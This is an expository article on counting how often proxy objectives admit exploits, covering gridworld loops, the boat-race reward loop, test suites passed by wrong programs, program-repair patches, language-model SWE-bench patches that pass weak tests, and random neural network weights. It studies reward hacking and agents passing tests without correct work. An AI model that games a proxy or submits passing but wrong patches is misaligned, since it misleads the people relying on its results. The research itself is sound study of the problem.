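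The experiment used 500 draws on a 4-by-3 gridworld from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. One cell is a wall, and the agent starts in the bottom left corner. The goal in the top right corner gives a reward of 1, and a lava pit just below it gives a reward of −1. Both end the episode. With four possible moves in each of the 11 open cells, there are 4¹¹ = 4,194,304 policies.

If moves always succeed, counting trajectories gives the exact fraction. Two routes reach the goal without touching the lava. Each fixes the action in five cells and leaves the other six free, so 2 × 4⁶ = 8,192 policies reach the goal, or one in 512. A sample of 500 policies has a 38% chance of containing none of them. The estimate would then be zero, which is within 0.2 percentage points of the truth but has a relative error of 100%. A reader could not tell from it that any successful policies exist. Estimating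 the fraction to within a tenth of its value takes about 200,000 draws, and halving the fraction doubles that number.

The estimated density in this experiment sometimes fell as τ rose, which the exact density cannot do. Using the same draws for every threshold prevents this.

Abel and colleagues also analyse a learner that works by guess and check. The number of draws it needs depends on the density of good policies and not directly on the size of the grid. At one in 512, it needs about 1,500 draws for a 95% chance of finding a good one. (Their published bound has the good and bad fractions the wrong way round, so it falls as bad policies become more common.)

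Abel and colleagues outline a scheme for estimating the density with good relative accuracy, however small it is. At first, the environment overrides the agent in every state and plays the best action, so every policy counts as good, provided the optimal policy does. The agent then gets control of one more state at each step. With two actions per state, at least half of the policies that were good before a step are still good after it, so sampling can accurately estimate the share that stays good. The product of these shares is the density. The scheme needs a way to sample evenly from the good policies at every step. They suspect that a fast method exists but did not have one.

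Their scheme doesn't work for exploits because it relies on a single best way to play the remaining states, and a high proxy return and a low true return can require different actions. The result of Delgrange and colleagues shows that this difficulty is general. An estimate with good relative accuracy must be zero when there are no exploits and above zero when there is at least one, so a fast method that produced such estimates in every environment would solve an NP-complete problem. An experimenter can still get accurate estimates in particular environments, but shouldn't expect one fast method to work in all of them.

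### Short loops get most of the weight

A trajectory that acts in k different cells matches |A|^(|S| − k) policies, so each extra cell divides the number of matching policies by |A|. With four moves, a loop over two cells matches 4,096 times as many policies as one particular route over eight.

In the textbook gridworld, the lava is four moves from the start and the goal is five. In total, 33,856 policies lead into the lava, about four times as many as reach the goal. The other 99% of policies reach neither.

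The boat race, one of the *AI Safety Gridworlds*, shows the effect on a real proxy. The track is a ring of eight squares around a wall, with a clockwise arrow on every second square. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and entering an arrow square in the direction of its arrow adds 3. The hidden return measures net clockwise progress. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes how the agent can exploit this proxy by stepping on and off a single arrow square, collecting the 3 repeatedly without making net progress.

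The ring has 4⁸ = 65,536 policies. Over 200 steps, the episode length in that paper, a boat that keeps going clockwise enters 100 arrow squares and finishes with a proxy return of 300 − 200 = 100, as does a boat that steps on and off the first arrow. Exactly one policy goes round, because that requires the right move on all eight squares. Stepping on and off the first arrow requires the right move on only two, so 4,096 policies do it, and another 273 go on to a later arrow and do the same there. With the proxy threshold at 100, the exploit fraction is 4,369 in 65,536, or 6.7%, and the conditional exploit share is 99.98%. The experimenters wanted well-behaved boats to start with, so they trained them on the hidden return, because an agent trained on the proxy alone finds the exploit by itself.

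Lengthening the corridor raises the conditional exploit share but leaves the exploit fraction unchanged. With ten cells before the goal instead of four, and the same start, proxy and 12 steps, the loops through cell 2 depend on the same two or three choices, so 3/8 of all policies still produce them. Reaching the goal now takes nine correct choices, which only 2 of the 1,024 policies make. The conditional exploit share therefore rises from 75% to 99.5% (384 of 386). Adding cells that no trajectory can reach would change neither figure, because it would multiply every count by the same factor.

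The weighting favours any short behaviour, whether or not it is an exploit. Half of the corridor's policies, for example, are failures that never leave cells 0 and 1. An exploit that depended on a long, exact sequence of moves, as some simulator bugs do, would get very little weight. An intended solution one step away would get a lot, as the goal did when the agent started in cell 3.

One can defend giving every policy equal weight because a short loop needs fewer correct choices, so a policy drawn at random is more likely to contain it. The objection is that 4,096 policies that do the same thing on the same two squares, and differ only in what they would do on six squares they never reach, are hardly 4,096 different solutions. The alternative is to count each trajectory once. In the corridor, which has five trajectories, this changes the exploit fraction only from 3/8 to 2/5 because the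 corridor is so short. The choice matters far more in the boat race, where so many policies share one trajectory.

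## Counting the programs that pass a test without being correct

Short programs can be counted in the same way as policies. The test suite is the proxy, and the true objective is the right output on every input. A program is an exploit if it passes all the tests but gives a wrong output on some other input.

### Five tests out of eight

A program with three yes-or-no inputs has 2³ = 8 possible input rows. Its output on each row is yes or no, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. If a test suite covers five of the rows, passing it fixes the output on those five and leaves the other three free, so 2³ = 8 functions pass. Only one of them is correct on all eight rows. The other seven are exploits, so the exploit fraction is 7/256 (about 2.7%) and the conditional exploit share is 7/8.

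If the tests leave m rows uncovered, 2^m functions pass and all but one are wrong. The conditional exploit share is therefore

1 − 2^−m

whichever function the programmer wanted. It is 1/2 with one untested row and 99.9% with ten. Each extra test roughly halves the number of exploits, but the conditional share barely moves until the tests cover almost everything. A function of ten inputs has 1,024 rows, for example. A suite that covers 1,000 of them still passes 2²⁴ functions, about 16.8 million, and all but one of those are wrong. Belrose and Pope's count of addition tables rests on the same arithmetic.

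This calculation counts a function with one wrong row as an exploit, just like a function with three. If seven correct rows out of eight were enough, four of the eight passing functions would count as intended solutions, and the conditional exploit share would drop from 7/8 to 1/2.

### Counting texts instead of functions

A programmer writes a text, and many texts can compute the same function. To count texts, an experimenter can proceed as follows.

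1. Fix a small grammar. Here, an expression is a variable (a, b or c), "not" followed by an expression, or two expressions joined by "and" or "or".
2. List the expressions by length, counting each variable and each operator as one symbol. Longer expressions are built from shorter ones. There are 3 expressions of length one, 3 of length two, 21 of length three, 57 of length four and 327 of length five, or 411 in total.
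3. Run each expression on all eight rows and record the outputs.
4. Merge the expressions that have the same eight outputs, and keep a tally of how many texts each group contains. The 411 texts compute only 40 different functions.
5. Check each group against the tested rows, then against all the rows.

Merging saves work when counting longer expressions. Replacing part of an expression with something that behaves identically never changes what the whole expression computes, so the experimenter can build longer expressions from one member of each group and multiply the tallies. When counting exploits, the experimenter can merge only expressions that agree on all eight rows, because merging those that agree on just the tests would put correct and wrong programs in the same group. Merging on the tests is enough for someone who only wants to find one passing program.

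Suppose the tests cover both rows where a and b are yes, with yes as the right answer, and three of the four rows where a is no, with no as the right answer. Of the 411 texts, 63 pass, and together they compute three functions.

| Function | Passing texts that compute it | Share of passing texts that are wrong if the programmer wanted this function |
|---|---|---|
| a | 35 | 44% |
| a and b | 24 | 62% |
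| a and (b or c) | 4 | 94% |

In all three cases, 88% of the passing functions are wrong. The share of passing texts that are wrong depends on how many short texts express the function the programmer wanted. The first function can be written in many ways, including "not not a" and "a or (a and c)", so a randomly chosen passing text is more likely to be correct if that function is the goal. Five of the eight passing functions have no text of five symbols or fewer, so the count of texts excludes them. Giving shorter texts more weight would change the shares again.

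### Small programs that forage

*A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions* (Ma and Hermundstad, 2024) carries out this kind of enumeration for a foraging task in which an animal repeatedly chooses between two ports. One port gives a reward 55% of the time and the other 5%, and these probabilities have a 5% chance of swapping on each step. A program for this task has up to five internal states. Each state specifies which port to visit, which state comes next after a reward, and which comes next after no reward.

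With M states, there are 2^M ways to assign ports to states and M^(2M) ways to arrange the transitions, so there are 312.5 million descriptions of five-state programs. Ma and Hermundstad merged descriptions that differed only in the numbering of the states, in which port was which, or in having redundant states. They also removed programs that get trapped in a subset of their states and programs that settle into a fixed rhythm. This left 263,428 five-state programs, and 268,536 programs in all. (The last rule excludes some real strategies, such as alternating between the ports whatever happens, so the list isn't quite every possible program.)

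Ma and Hermundstad called a program good if it earned more reward than "win-stay, lose-go", a two-state program that stays at a port after a reward and switches after a miss. Of the 268,536 programs, 4,230 (1.6%) were good. The textbook approach to the task is Bayesian: the animal keeps updating a probability for which port is better. Only 58 of the good programs had the structure of a simplified Bayesian strategy. A researcher would have been unlikely to design the others by hand.

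The good programs varied more in structure than in behaviour. Most were hard to tell apart by their sequences of choices. About one in eight had a distinctive pattern of choices that also differed from those of the Bayesian programs, and these fell into nine groups. Nearly all the good programs were connected by changes to a single transition or port at a time, with every program along the way also good. A search that made such small changes found most of the good programs after examining a small part of the space.

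The figure of 1.6% depends on the task. Ma and Hermundstad chose payout and swap rates that left a wide gap between win-stay, lose-go and the best possible strategy. When the ports swap more often, the gap narrows, leaving little room for a program to improve on win-stay, lose-go. They also scored the programs on only one reward, so the study gives the share that meet a threshold, not the share that are exploits. But the list is short enough to score again under a second reward, which would give an exact exploit fraction across a quarter of a million distinct programs.

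Correa, Griffiths and Daw (2024), in *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning*, studied a similar problem, a two-armed bandit in which a player gets 20 tries at two options with fixed but unknown payout rates. Their programs could use arithmetic, logic and a four-number memory. This made the space much too large to list, so they sampled it with a random search that favours short programs and high scores. The search rediscovered win-stay, lose-go. It also found a better strategy that keeps a running tally of wins and losses for each option, and several versions that track only part of this information. Because the search favours some programs over others, the number of times it finds a strategy does not give that strategy's share of the space.

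They did exhaustively search one small family of strategies, those that learn only from wins or only from losses. The best of these learned from wins and chose partly at random. Without the randomness, a player who ignores losses keeps choosing the first option that produces a win forever.

### Wrong patches in real software

Program repair tools come closest to counting exploits in practical software. Such a tool takes a program with a known bug and a test suite with at least one failing test. It generates many small edits, called patches, and looks for one that makes every test pass.

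A patch can pass its tests for the wrong reason. *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (Noller, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes a function that copies a requested number of characters from one text to another and crashes if the request is too long. In all three tests, the right number of characters to copy is three. A patch that always stops after three characters passes them, but it cuts longer texts short and can still crash on shorter ones.

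Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, measured how common wrong patches are. They ran two repair tools, SPR and Prophet, on 69 real bugs from eight large open-source projects. Both tools generate the same patches, such as adding a condition to a statement or replacing one variable with another, but try them in different orders. SPR follows hand-written rules, while Prophet uses a statistical model trained on patches by human programmers. They let the tools edit the 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 statements most likely to contain the bug, with or without each of two extra types of edit. This gave 16 search spaces per bug and 1,104 in total.

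For 45 of the 69 bugs, none of the 16 spaces contained a correct patch. For the other 24, there was usually just one, and never more than four. Long and Rinard ran both tools on every space for those 24 bugs, for up to 12 hours each, and checked all the patches that passed. Wrong patches that passed were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones, but only tens of times as common for the PHP interpreter. PHP had 8,471 tests, and no other project had more than 773.

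The raw counts give a conditional exploit share, the fraction of passing patches that are wrong. With the standard search space of 200 statements and no extra edits, Prophet found 2,564 passing patches for the bugs outside PHP, and 7 of them were correct, so 99.7% were wrong. For PHP it found 285, of which 18 were correct, so 94% were wrong. For three PHP bugs, every passing patch was correct. That result is consistent with the Boolean formula, in which a suite must cover nearly every row to make much difference. The formula allows every possible function, while a repair tool considers only small edits to a program that mostly works, and a good test suite can eliminate nearly all of those edits.

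These percentages cover only the patches that Prophet reached in 12 hours. Since it tries the most promising patches first, the share of wrong patches in a whole space could be higher. Long and Rinard report the size of each space in templates, and one template can produce many patches, so the exploit fraction can't be calculated from their figures.

PHP differs from the other projects in more than its tests, so the comparison doesn't prove that the tests caused the different results. Noller and colleagues varied the tests within one project. They gave an older tool, GenProg, the exact location of 43 PHP bugs and an hour for each. With the full test suite, it found no passing patches. When they removed the tests that the buggy program already passed, GenProg found passing patches for 10 bugs but a correct patch for only 1. Weaker tests let wrong patches through, although part of the increase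 may have come from GenProg being able to try more patches in an hour with fewer tests to run.

Many of the wrong patches only delete code. If the failing test runs code that few other tests use, removing that code can make the whole suite pass while breaking a feature that people rely on. Long and Rinard report that most patches from GenProg and two similar tools did this.

### Why a larger search found fewer correct patches

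In Long and Rinard's experiments, the repair tool Prophet fixed fewer bugs correctly when its search space was enlarged, even though the larger space contained correct patches for five more bugs. The table covers the bugs that had a correct patch in the search space.

| Prophet's result | Standard space (200 statements) | Largest space (2,000 statements, both extra types of edit) |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a correct patch in the space | 19 | 24 |
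| First passing patch is correct | 15 | 6 |
| First passing patch is wrong | 4 | 11 |
| No passing patch within 12 hours | 0 | 7 |

Long and Rinard give two reasons. The larger space takes longer to search because every extra candidate needs testing, and Prophet ran out of time on seven bugs that it could in principle have fixed. The larger space also contains more wrong patches that pass, and a tool that stops at the first passing patch never gets to a correct one further down the list. Weak tests make both problems worse. They let more wrong patches through, and each of these takes longer to test, because the tool can reject a patch at the first failed test but must run the entire suite on one that passes.

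The order of the search also matters a great deal. In the standard space, Prophet's first passing patch was correct for 15 of 19 bugs, even though the great majority of passing patches were wrong. Long and Rinard also calculated how many bugs a programmer would find a correct patch for by reading the first ten passing patches for each bug. Outside PHP, the number was five in Prophet's order but only about two in random order. For PHP, the figures were 11 and about 10, so Prophet's ranking helped more outside PHP, where the tests were weak.

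### Patches written by language models

Language models write patches directly instead of choosing from a list of small edits. The usual benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real problems from Python projects, and a problem counts as solved if the model's patch passes tests that the model can't see. Several teams have examined how many of these passing patches are wrong. That fraction is a conditional exploit share, but it covers only the patches that trained models submit, not all possible patches.

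Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied patches written by three tools built on language models. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original programmers changed when they fixed the problem. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to compare each patch with the human fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. Different behavior isn't necessarily wrong, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong.

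Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a higher share. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked systems and used a language model to strengthen the tests. The model first wrote tests for code the original suite had missed. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the collected patches (19.8%) and cut the top system's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, a password had to be converted to text before use, but the original test only tried a password that was already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed.

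An earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark had rejected only 105 of those 11,041 patches, or about 1%. The patches were identical, so the measured share of wrong ones depended on how thorough the tests were. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. In 47 the logic was wrong, and in 35 the patch handled the main case but missed others. The tests in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, were no better. On a sample from it, stronger tests reduced scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified, even though systems already score much lower on SWE-bench Pro.

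Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the human fix, and corrected these tests before reporting the 19.8%. Leaving those tasks out instead would reduce the rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flags 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro because their original tests may also reject correct patches. Human checks don't settle every case. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), two of the researchers independently reviewed 15 passing patches that language models had labelled as wrong. One agreed with the label for 10 of them and the other for 12.

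With thorough tests, the share of passing programs that are incorrect can be much lower. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took 216 model-written fixes for short programming puzzles, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests but differed from the reference solution. The source website's full hidden test suite rejected only 4 (1.85%). These puzzles have precisely stated inputs and outputs, which makes them easier to test than a change to a large project.

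Models also write and choose tests for their own work, and these tests are a weaker proxy for correctness. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), models wrote test suites from a description of what a program should do, and the researchers ran the suites on versions of the program that each broke one requirement. The best model's suites caught just over half of the broken versions. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 attempts by one model, each at the point where a test the model had chosen passed for the first time. In about half of them, the model had run the file or module that contained the benchmark's hidden tests, yet 28% of the patches from those attempts failed the hidden tests.

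## Sampling the weights of tiny networks

A neural network computes its output from its inputs and a list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. To measure an exploit fraction for networks, an experimenter fixes the architecture (how many neurons there are and how they connect) and treats each setting of the weights as one solution.

If every weight can take only two values, such as −1 and +1, a network with N weights has 2^N possible settings. A computer that checks a million settings a second would take about a second to check all 1,048,576 settings of a network with 20 weights. It would need nearly 13 days for 40 weights and more than 36,000 years for 60. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied image classifiers with binary weights. Their smallest classifier has 75,958 weights, and they call direct counting infeasible and use a method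 designed for rare solutions instead.

Calculating an exploit fraction requires the share of weight settings that compute each function, which not every exhaustive study of small networks measures. In *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, Talpir and Schneidman (2026) listed all 64 ways to wire three neurons together and trained each wiring on all 256 yes-or-no functions of three inputs. They did the same for four neurons, with 4,096 wirings and 65,536 functions. They recorded which functions each wiring learned, but not the share of weight settings that compute each function, because they trained the weights instead of listing them.

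The experimenter has to sample real-valued weights rather than enumerate them. No probability distribution is uniform over all real numbers, so the experimenter must choose a range or spread for the samples.

### Random weight guessing

*Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu, 2020) provides a good model procedure. To find out how hard five standard control tasks are, independently of any particular learning algorithm, it leaves out learning and measures how much of the weight space holds acceptable solutions.

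1. Choose an architecture. They used three: a linear controller, whose inputs connect directly to its outputs, a network with one hidden layer of four neurons, and a network with two such layers.
2. Draw every weight independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Repeat this until there are 10,000 networks for each architecture.
3. Run each network for 20 episodes without any training, and record the total reward each time.
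4. Average each network's 20 scores, then plot a histogram of the averages. A second plot shows how much each network's score varied between episodes.

In CartPole, one of the tasks, a cart has to keep a pole balanced by moving left or right. The highest possible score is 200, and an average above 195 counts as solving it. Over 3% of the untrained linear controllers, which have just eight weights, solved the task. At that rate, guess and check would find a solution in about 33 draws on average. Oller and colleagues conclude that CartPole is too easy to be a useful test of sophisticated algorithms. The 200,000 episodes behind the 3% figure took about three minutes on a 32-core machine.

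The architecture mattered much more in a task where a car has to climb out of a valley using a continuously adjustable push. None of the 10,000 linear controllers averaged above zero, while the best network with two hidden layers averaged 96.1, above the score of 90 that counts as solving the task. A fraction measured for one architecture may therefore be a very poor guide to the fraction for another.

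### Recording both returns

Random weight guessing needs only a small change to measure exploits. For each network, the experimenter records the average proxy return and the average true return over the same episodes, then plots the pairs in a two-dimensional histogram. Exploits fall in the corner with high proxy return and low true return, and the counts give both the exploit fraction and the conditional exploit share.

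If the experimenter has listed every network, this histogram is the joint density of states, which gives the number of solutions at each pair of scores. A random sample estimates it. Counts often differ between squares by factors of thousands, so a logarithmic colour scale helps.

The four-cell corridor is a good first test because the answer is known exactly. The network takes the number of the current cell, x, as input and computes wx + b. It moves right if the result is positive and left otherwise. The weight w and the bias term b both come from a standard normal distribution.

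| Condition on w and b | What the agent does | Share of networks | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves left in cell 1 | Stays in cells 0 and 1 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Right in 1, left in 2 | Shuttles between 1 and 2 | 5.1% | 6 | 0 |
| Right in 1 and 2, left in 3 | Shuttles between 2 and 3 | 2.3% | 6 | 0 |
| Right in 1, 2 and 3 | Reaches the goal | 42.6% | 4 | 1 |

We can calculate these shares from angles. If we plot w against b, the normal distribution looks the same in every direction, so the probability of a wedge is its angle divided by 360 degrees. A network is an exploit if w is negative and b lies between |w| and 3|w|. That wedge covers about 26.6 degrees, so the exploit share is 7.4%. A sample of 10,000 networks should contain around 740 exploits, and a program that finds 2,000 has a bug.

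The conditional exploit share is 14.8%, compared with 75% when every policy counted equally. The corridor, rewards and thresholds are the same, but this network can change direction at most once along the corridor. It can therefore produce only 8 of the 16 policies, and it often produces the one that always moves right, which is an intended solution. A network with a separate input for each cell and a separate weight for each move would give 75% again, because its choice in each cell would be an independent coin toss.

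### Many weight settings for one function

In the corridor, a wedge of weight settings produces the same policy. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied how different weight settings produce the same function in larger networks. The parameter-function map takes each weight setting to the function the network computes with it. A function's probability is the chance that randomly drawn weights produce it.

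Valle Pérez and colleagues' main experiment used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. Its neurons were ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. They drew up to 10¹⁰ weight settings, ran each network on all 128 combinations, and counted how often each function came up.

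Some functions came up again and again in the ten billion draws, which would almost certainly have produced no repeats if all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely. The frequencies covered about ten orders of magnitude, the most that a sample of this size can show. They closely followed Zipf's law, in which the second most common function is half as probable as the most common one, the third is a third as probable, and so on. Extrapolating this pattern to all 2¹²⁸ functions gives probabilities that cover about 39 orders of magnitude.

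The most probable functions were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs and measured its complexity, K(f), by how well a standard compression method could shorten it. They proposed an upper limit on a function's probability,

P(f) ≤ 2^(c − aK(f))

where a and c are constants that depend on the network. The limit falls exponentially as complexity rises, so a complicated function cannot be common. A simple function can still be rare, however. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018), which supports the general finding with a proof that such networks are insensitive to large changes in their inputs, makes the same reservation.

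In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved an exact result for a perceptron, a network with no hidden layer that answers yes if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. The perceptron has no bias term, and its weights are as likely to be negative as positive. With n yes-or-no inputs, the number of truth-table rows on which it answers yes is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

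The proof works by choosing the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. Each of the 2ⁿ patterns of signs is equally likely, and each gives a different number of yes rows. With seven inputs, "always no" therefore has a probability of 1/128, because it is the only function with no yes rows. The same total probability is split among a great many functions with 64 yes rows.

For example, with two inputs, a and b, the perceptron can compute six functions. "Always no" and "a or b" each have probability 1/4. The other four ("a", "b", "a but not b" and "b but not a") each have probability 1/8. Suppose the tests check that the answer is yes whenever a is on, whether or not b is. Only "a or b" and "a" pass. Counting functions gives a conditional exploit share of 1/2, whichever of the two the designer wanted. Counting weight settings gives 1/3 if the designer wanted "a or b" and 2/3 if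 the designer wanted "a".

So the Boolean formula from the last section doesn't carry over to networks. In that formula, nearly all the functions that pass an incomplete test suite are wrong, but in networks the functions that pass have very unequal probabilities. A simple intended function may take up much of the weight space that passes the tests, and a simple exploit that also passes may take up more than the intended function.

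### Which networks favour simple functions?

The 2018 experiments used ReLU networks, but other networks can behave differently. In *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, Yang and Salman (2019) repeated the Boolean experiment with 10,000 draws per setting. In their ReLU networks, one function came up more than 10% of the time. They traced this to networks whose output was nearly constant, which is the simplest behaviour a network can have. When they switched to erf neurons, which have an S-shaped response, and increased the weight variance to 4, no function came up twice.

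Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured the effect of weight scale in more detail, with 10⁸ draws of ten-layer networks of tanh neurons, which also have an S-shaped response. Raising the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8 weakened the preference for simple functions. They estimate that even at 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But complicated functions are so much more numerous that a random draw was far more likely to give one at 8 than at 1. In ReLU networks, the same change in standard deviation made hardly any difference.

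*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) tested more kinds of architecture and reached a similar conclusion. Nearly all of the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. Networks with tanh or sine neurons computed much more complicated functions as depth or weight size increased. Layer normalisation (which rescales the signals inside a network) removed the effect of weight size, while connections that skip over layers kept the functions simple at any depth. Making the layers wider had no effect. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for simple functions, and its outputs looked like white noise when its weights were random.

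The 2018 finding has held up for ReLU networks and several other common designs, but not for all neural networks. It also seems to extend to transformers, the architecture behind language models. Teney and colleagues found that transformers with random weights produce simple sequences, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites other work in which transformers are biased towards functions that depend on few of their inputs.

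Other researchers have studied random networks that fit their training data, which is closer to measuring a conditional exploit share. According to *Deep lifts* (2026), Buzaglo and colleagues showed in 2024 that such networks also do well on new data, provided the data contain no errors and a network of that kind can compute the right answers. Harel and colleagues extended the result to data with errors, but only for yes-or-no classification and binary weights.

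### How much a sample can tell

Suppose k of n sampled networks are exploits. The estimated exploit fraction is p = k/n, and an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 300 exploits in 10,000 networks, the interval for the share of exploits runs from about 2.7% to 3.3%. The relative error depends almost entirely on the number of exploits found. Finding 100 exploits gives an estimate within about 20% of the true share, whether the sample contained a thousand networks or a billion, though the estimate from a thousand is slightly more precise.

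The formula fails when there are only a few exploits. For three in 10,000, it gives an interval that starts below zero. An exact binomial interval, which most statistics software can calculate, runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 in 10,000. The upper end is roughly 14 times the lower one, so reporting "0.03%" from such a sample without an interval implies much more precision than the sample supports.

If the sample contains no exploits, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which is wrong. The correct bound comes from the probability that n independent draws contain no exploits, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true fraction is p. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n. Finding no exploits in 10,000 networks therefore means that the fraction is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

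For the conditional exploit share, n is the number of networks that met the proxy threshold, which may be tiny. If 300 of the 10,000 networks met it and none was an exploit, the conditional share is below about 1%. If only five met it, the bound is 45%. The 3/n rule would give 60%, because it is accurate only when n is fairly large. The exploit fraction is below 0.03% in both cases, so an experiment can bound the exploit fraction tightly and still leave the conditional share almost unknown.

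The sample size is the number of networks, so running 10,000 networks for 20 episodes each gives 10,000 independent draws, not 200,000.

Probability estimates for individual functions need the same care. Valle Pérez and colleagues left out of their plot of probability against complexity any function that appeared only once in 10⁸ draws. One appearance gives an estimated probability of 10⁻⁸, but the true probability could be far lower, because when there are a huge number of very rare functions, a few are bound to turn up.

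### Weight scale, bias terms and episodes

These intervals don't account for mistakes in the set-up. A common one is to report a fraction without the weight scale. The scale makes no difference for a linear controller that has no bias terms and picks the action with the highest output, because doubling every weight doubles every output and leaves the same action on top. The CartPole figure of 3% therefore doesn't depend on the scale. In networks with hidden layers of tanh neurons, the scale can matter because large weights push each neuron towards one end of its range, making it act more like a switch. Oller and colleagues saw no need to tune the scale for their small networks, but warn that it may be critical in other applications.

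The scale can also be a poor match for trained networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the variance of weights after training was about ten times smaller than the variance they had assumed for random networks. Anyone comparing a sampled fraction with training results should at least repeat the sampling at the scale from which training starts.

Removing the bias term b lowers the corridor network's exploit fraction from 7.4% to zero. The network then computes wx, which has the same sign in cells 1, 2 and 3, so half the networks go straight to the goal and half never leave the first two cells. The exploit fraction also depends on the spread of b. With w unchanged, it is 3.1% when b has a standard deviation of 10 and 1.1% when the standard deviation is 0.1. A large bias term outweighs the input, so the network tends to choose the same action in every cell. Mingard and colleagues (2019)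 found the same pattern in perceptrons, where "always yes" and "always no" each approach a probability of 1/2 as the bias term grows.

Oller and colleagues ran all their architectures with and without bias terms and were surprised that the networks without them generally did better. In the car task, adding bias terms to the networks with two hidden layers cut the best average score from 96.1 to 74.2 and the 99.9th-percentile score from 73.5 to zero. A report should therefore give the spread of the bias terms separately from the other weights, or say that the networks have no bias terms.

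Testing each network on too few episodes can fill the sample with false positives. In CartPole, networks with middling averages tended to succeed in some episodes and fail in others, depending on how the cart and pole started. An erratic network that scores 200 half the time and 100 the other half would pass a threshold of 195 on a single episode with probability 1/2, but its average over 20 episodes would reach 195 only about once in 50,000 tries. If a sample of 10,000 contains ten reliable networks and 1,000 of these erratic ones, a single-episode test would pass about 510 networks, of which only ten are reliable.

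The true return has the same problem. It usually takes little compute to run a few episodes for every network and then many fresh ones for those whose averages fall near or above the proxy threshold. Those networks should then be classified using only the fresh episodes, because the first batch helped to select them and tends to overestimate their returns.

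## Choosing what to count over: policies, functions, parameters or programs

The exploit fraction for the four-cell corridor was 37.5% when every policy had equal weight and 7.4% when the solutions were random parameter settings for a small network. Both figures are correct, but they use different measures, meaning that they weight behaviours differently. The environment and the thresholds determine only which behaviours are exploits. Someone free to choose the weights could produce any fraction from 0% to 100%, so an exploit fraction can't be interpreted unless the experimenter states the measure.

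### One corridor, six measures

The corridor's rules and thresholds are the same in every row of this table.

| Measure | Exploits | Intended solutions | Conditional exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per policy | 6/16 (37.5%) | 2/16 (12.5%) | 75% |
| Equal weight per distinct trajectory | 2/5 (40%) | 1/5 (20%) | 67% |
| Equal weight per policy that a one-input threshold unit can produce | 2/8 (25%) | 2/8 (25%) | 50% |
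| Random weights for that unit | 7.4% | 42.6% | 15% |
| Random weights, with the cell numbers centred on zero | 23.0% | 27.0% | 46% |
| Random repeating strings of actions | 12.5% | 37.5% | 25% |

The threshold unit, the small network from the last section, moves right when wx + b is positive and can produce only eight of the 16 policies. Two of the eight go right in cells 1, 2 and 3 and reach the goal, two turn back at cell 2 or 3, and four go left in cell 1 and fail.

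The last row treats a solution as a program, a string of one or two actions that the agent repeats until the episode ends, without checking where it is. The two lengths are equally likely, and so are all the strings of a given length. "Right" therefore has a probability of 1/4 and "right, right" has 1/8, and both reach the goal. "Right, left" also has a probability of 1/8, and it moves the agent back and forth between cells 1 and 2. The other three strings never reach cell 2.

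The choice of measure even affects whether exploits are more common than intended solutions. Exploits are three times as common in the first row and a third as common in the last.

### Deriving the parameter figure

A unit, as before, is an exploit if w is negative and b lies between |w| and 3|w|, which means its switching point, where wx + b crosses zero, falls between 1 and 3. On a graph with w horizontal and b vertical, the limits b = |w| and b = 3|w| are lines at arctan 1 = 45° and arctan 3 = 71.6° to the negative w axis, so the exploit fraction is (71.6 − 45)/360, or 7.4%. Half of all units go right in cell 1, and the ones among them that aren't exploits (42.6% of all units) are intended solutions.

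Subtracting 1.5 from every cell number makes the inputs −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Centring inputs like this is routine when preparing data for a network. It doesn't change which policies the unit can produce, because w(x − 1.5) + b equals wx plus a bias of b − 1.5w. But exploits now have a negative w and a b between −0.5|w| and 1.5|w|. That wedge covers arctan 0.5 + arctan 1.5 = 82.9°, so the exploit fraction rises to 23.0%.

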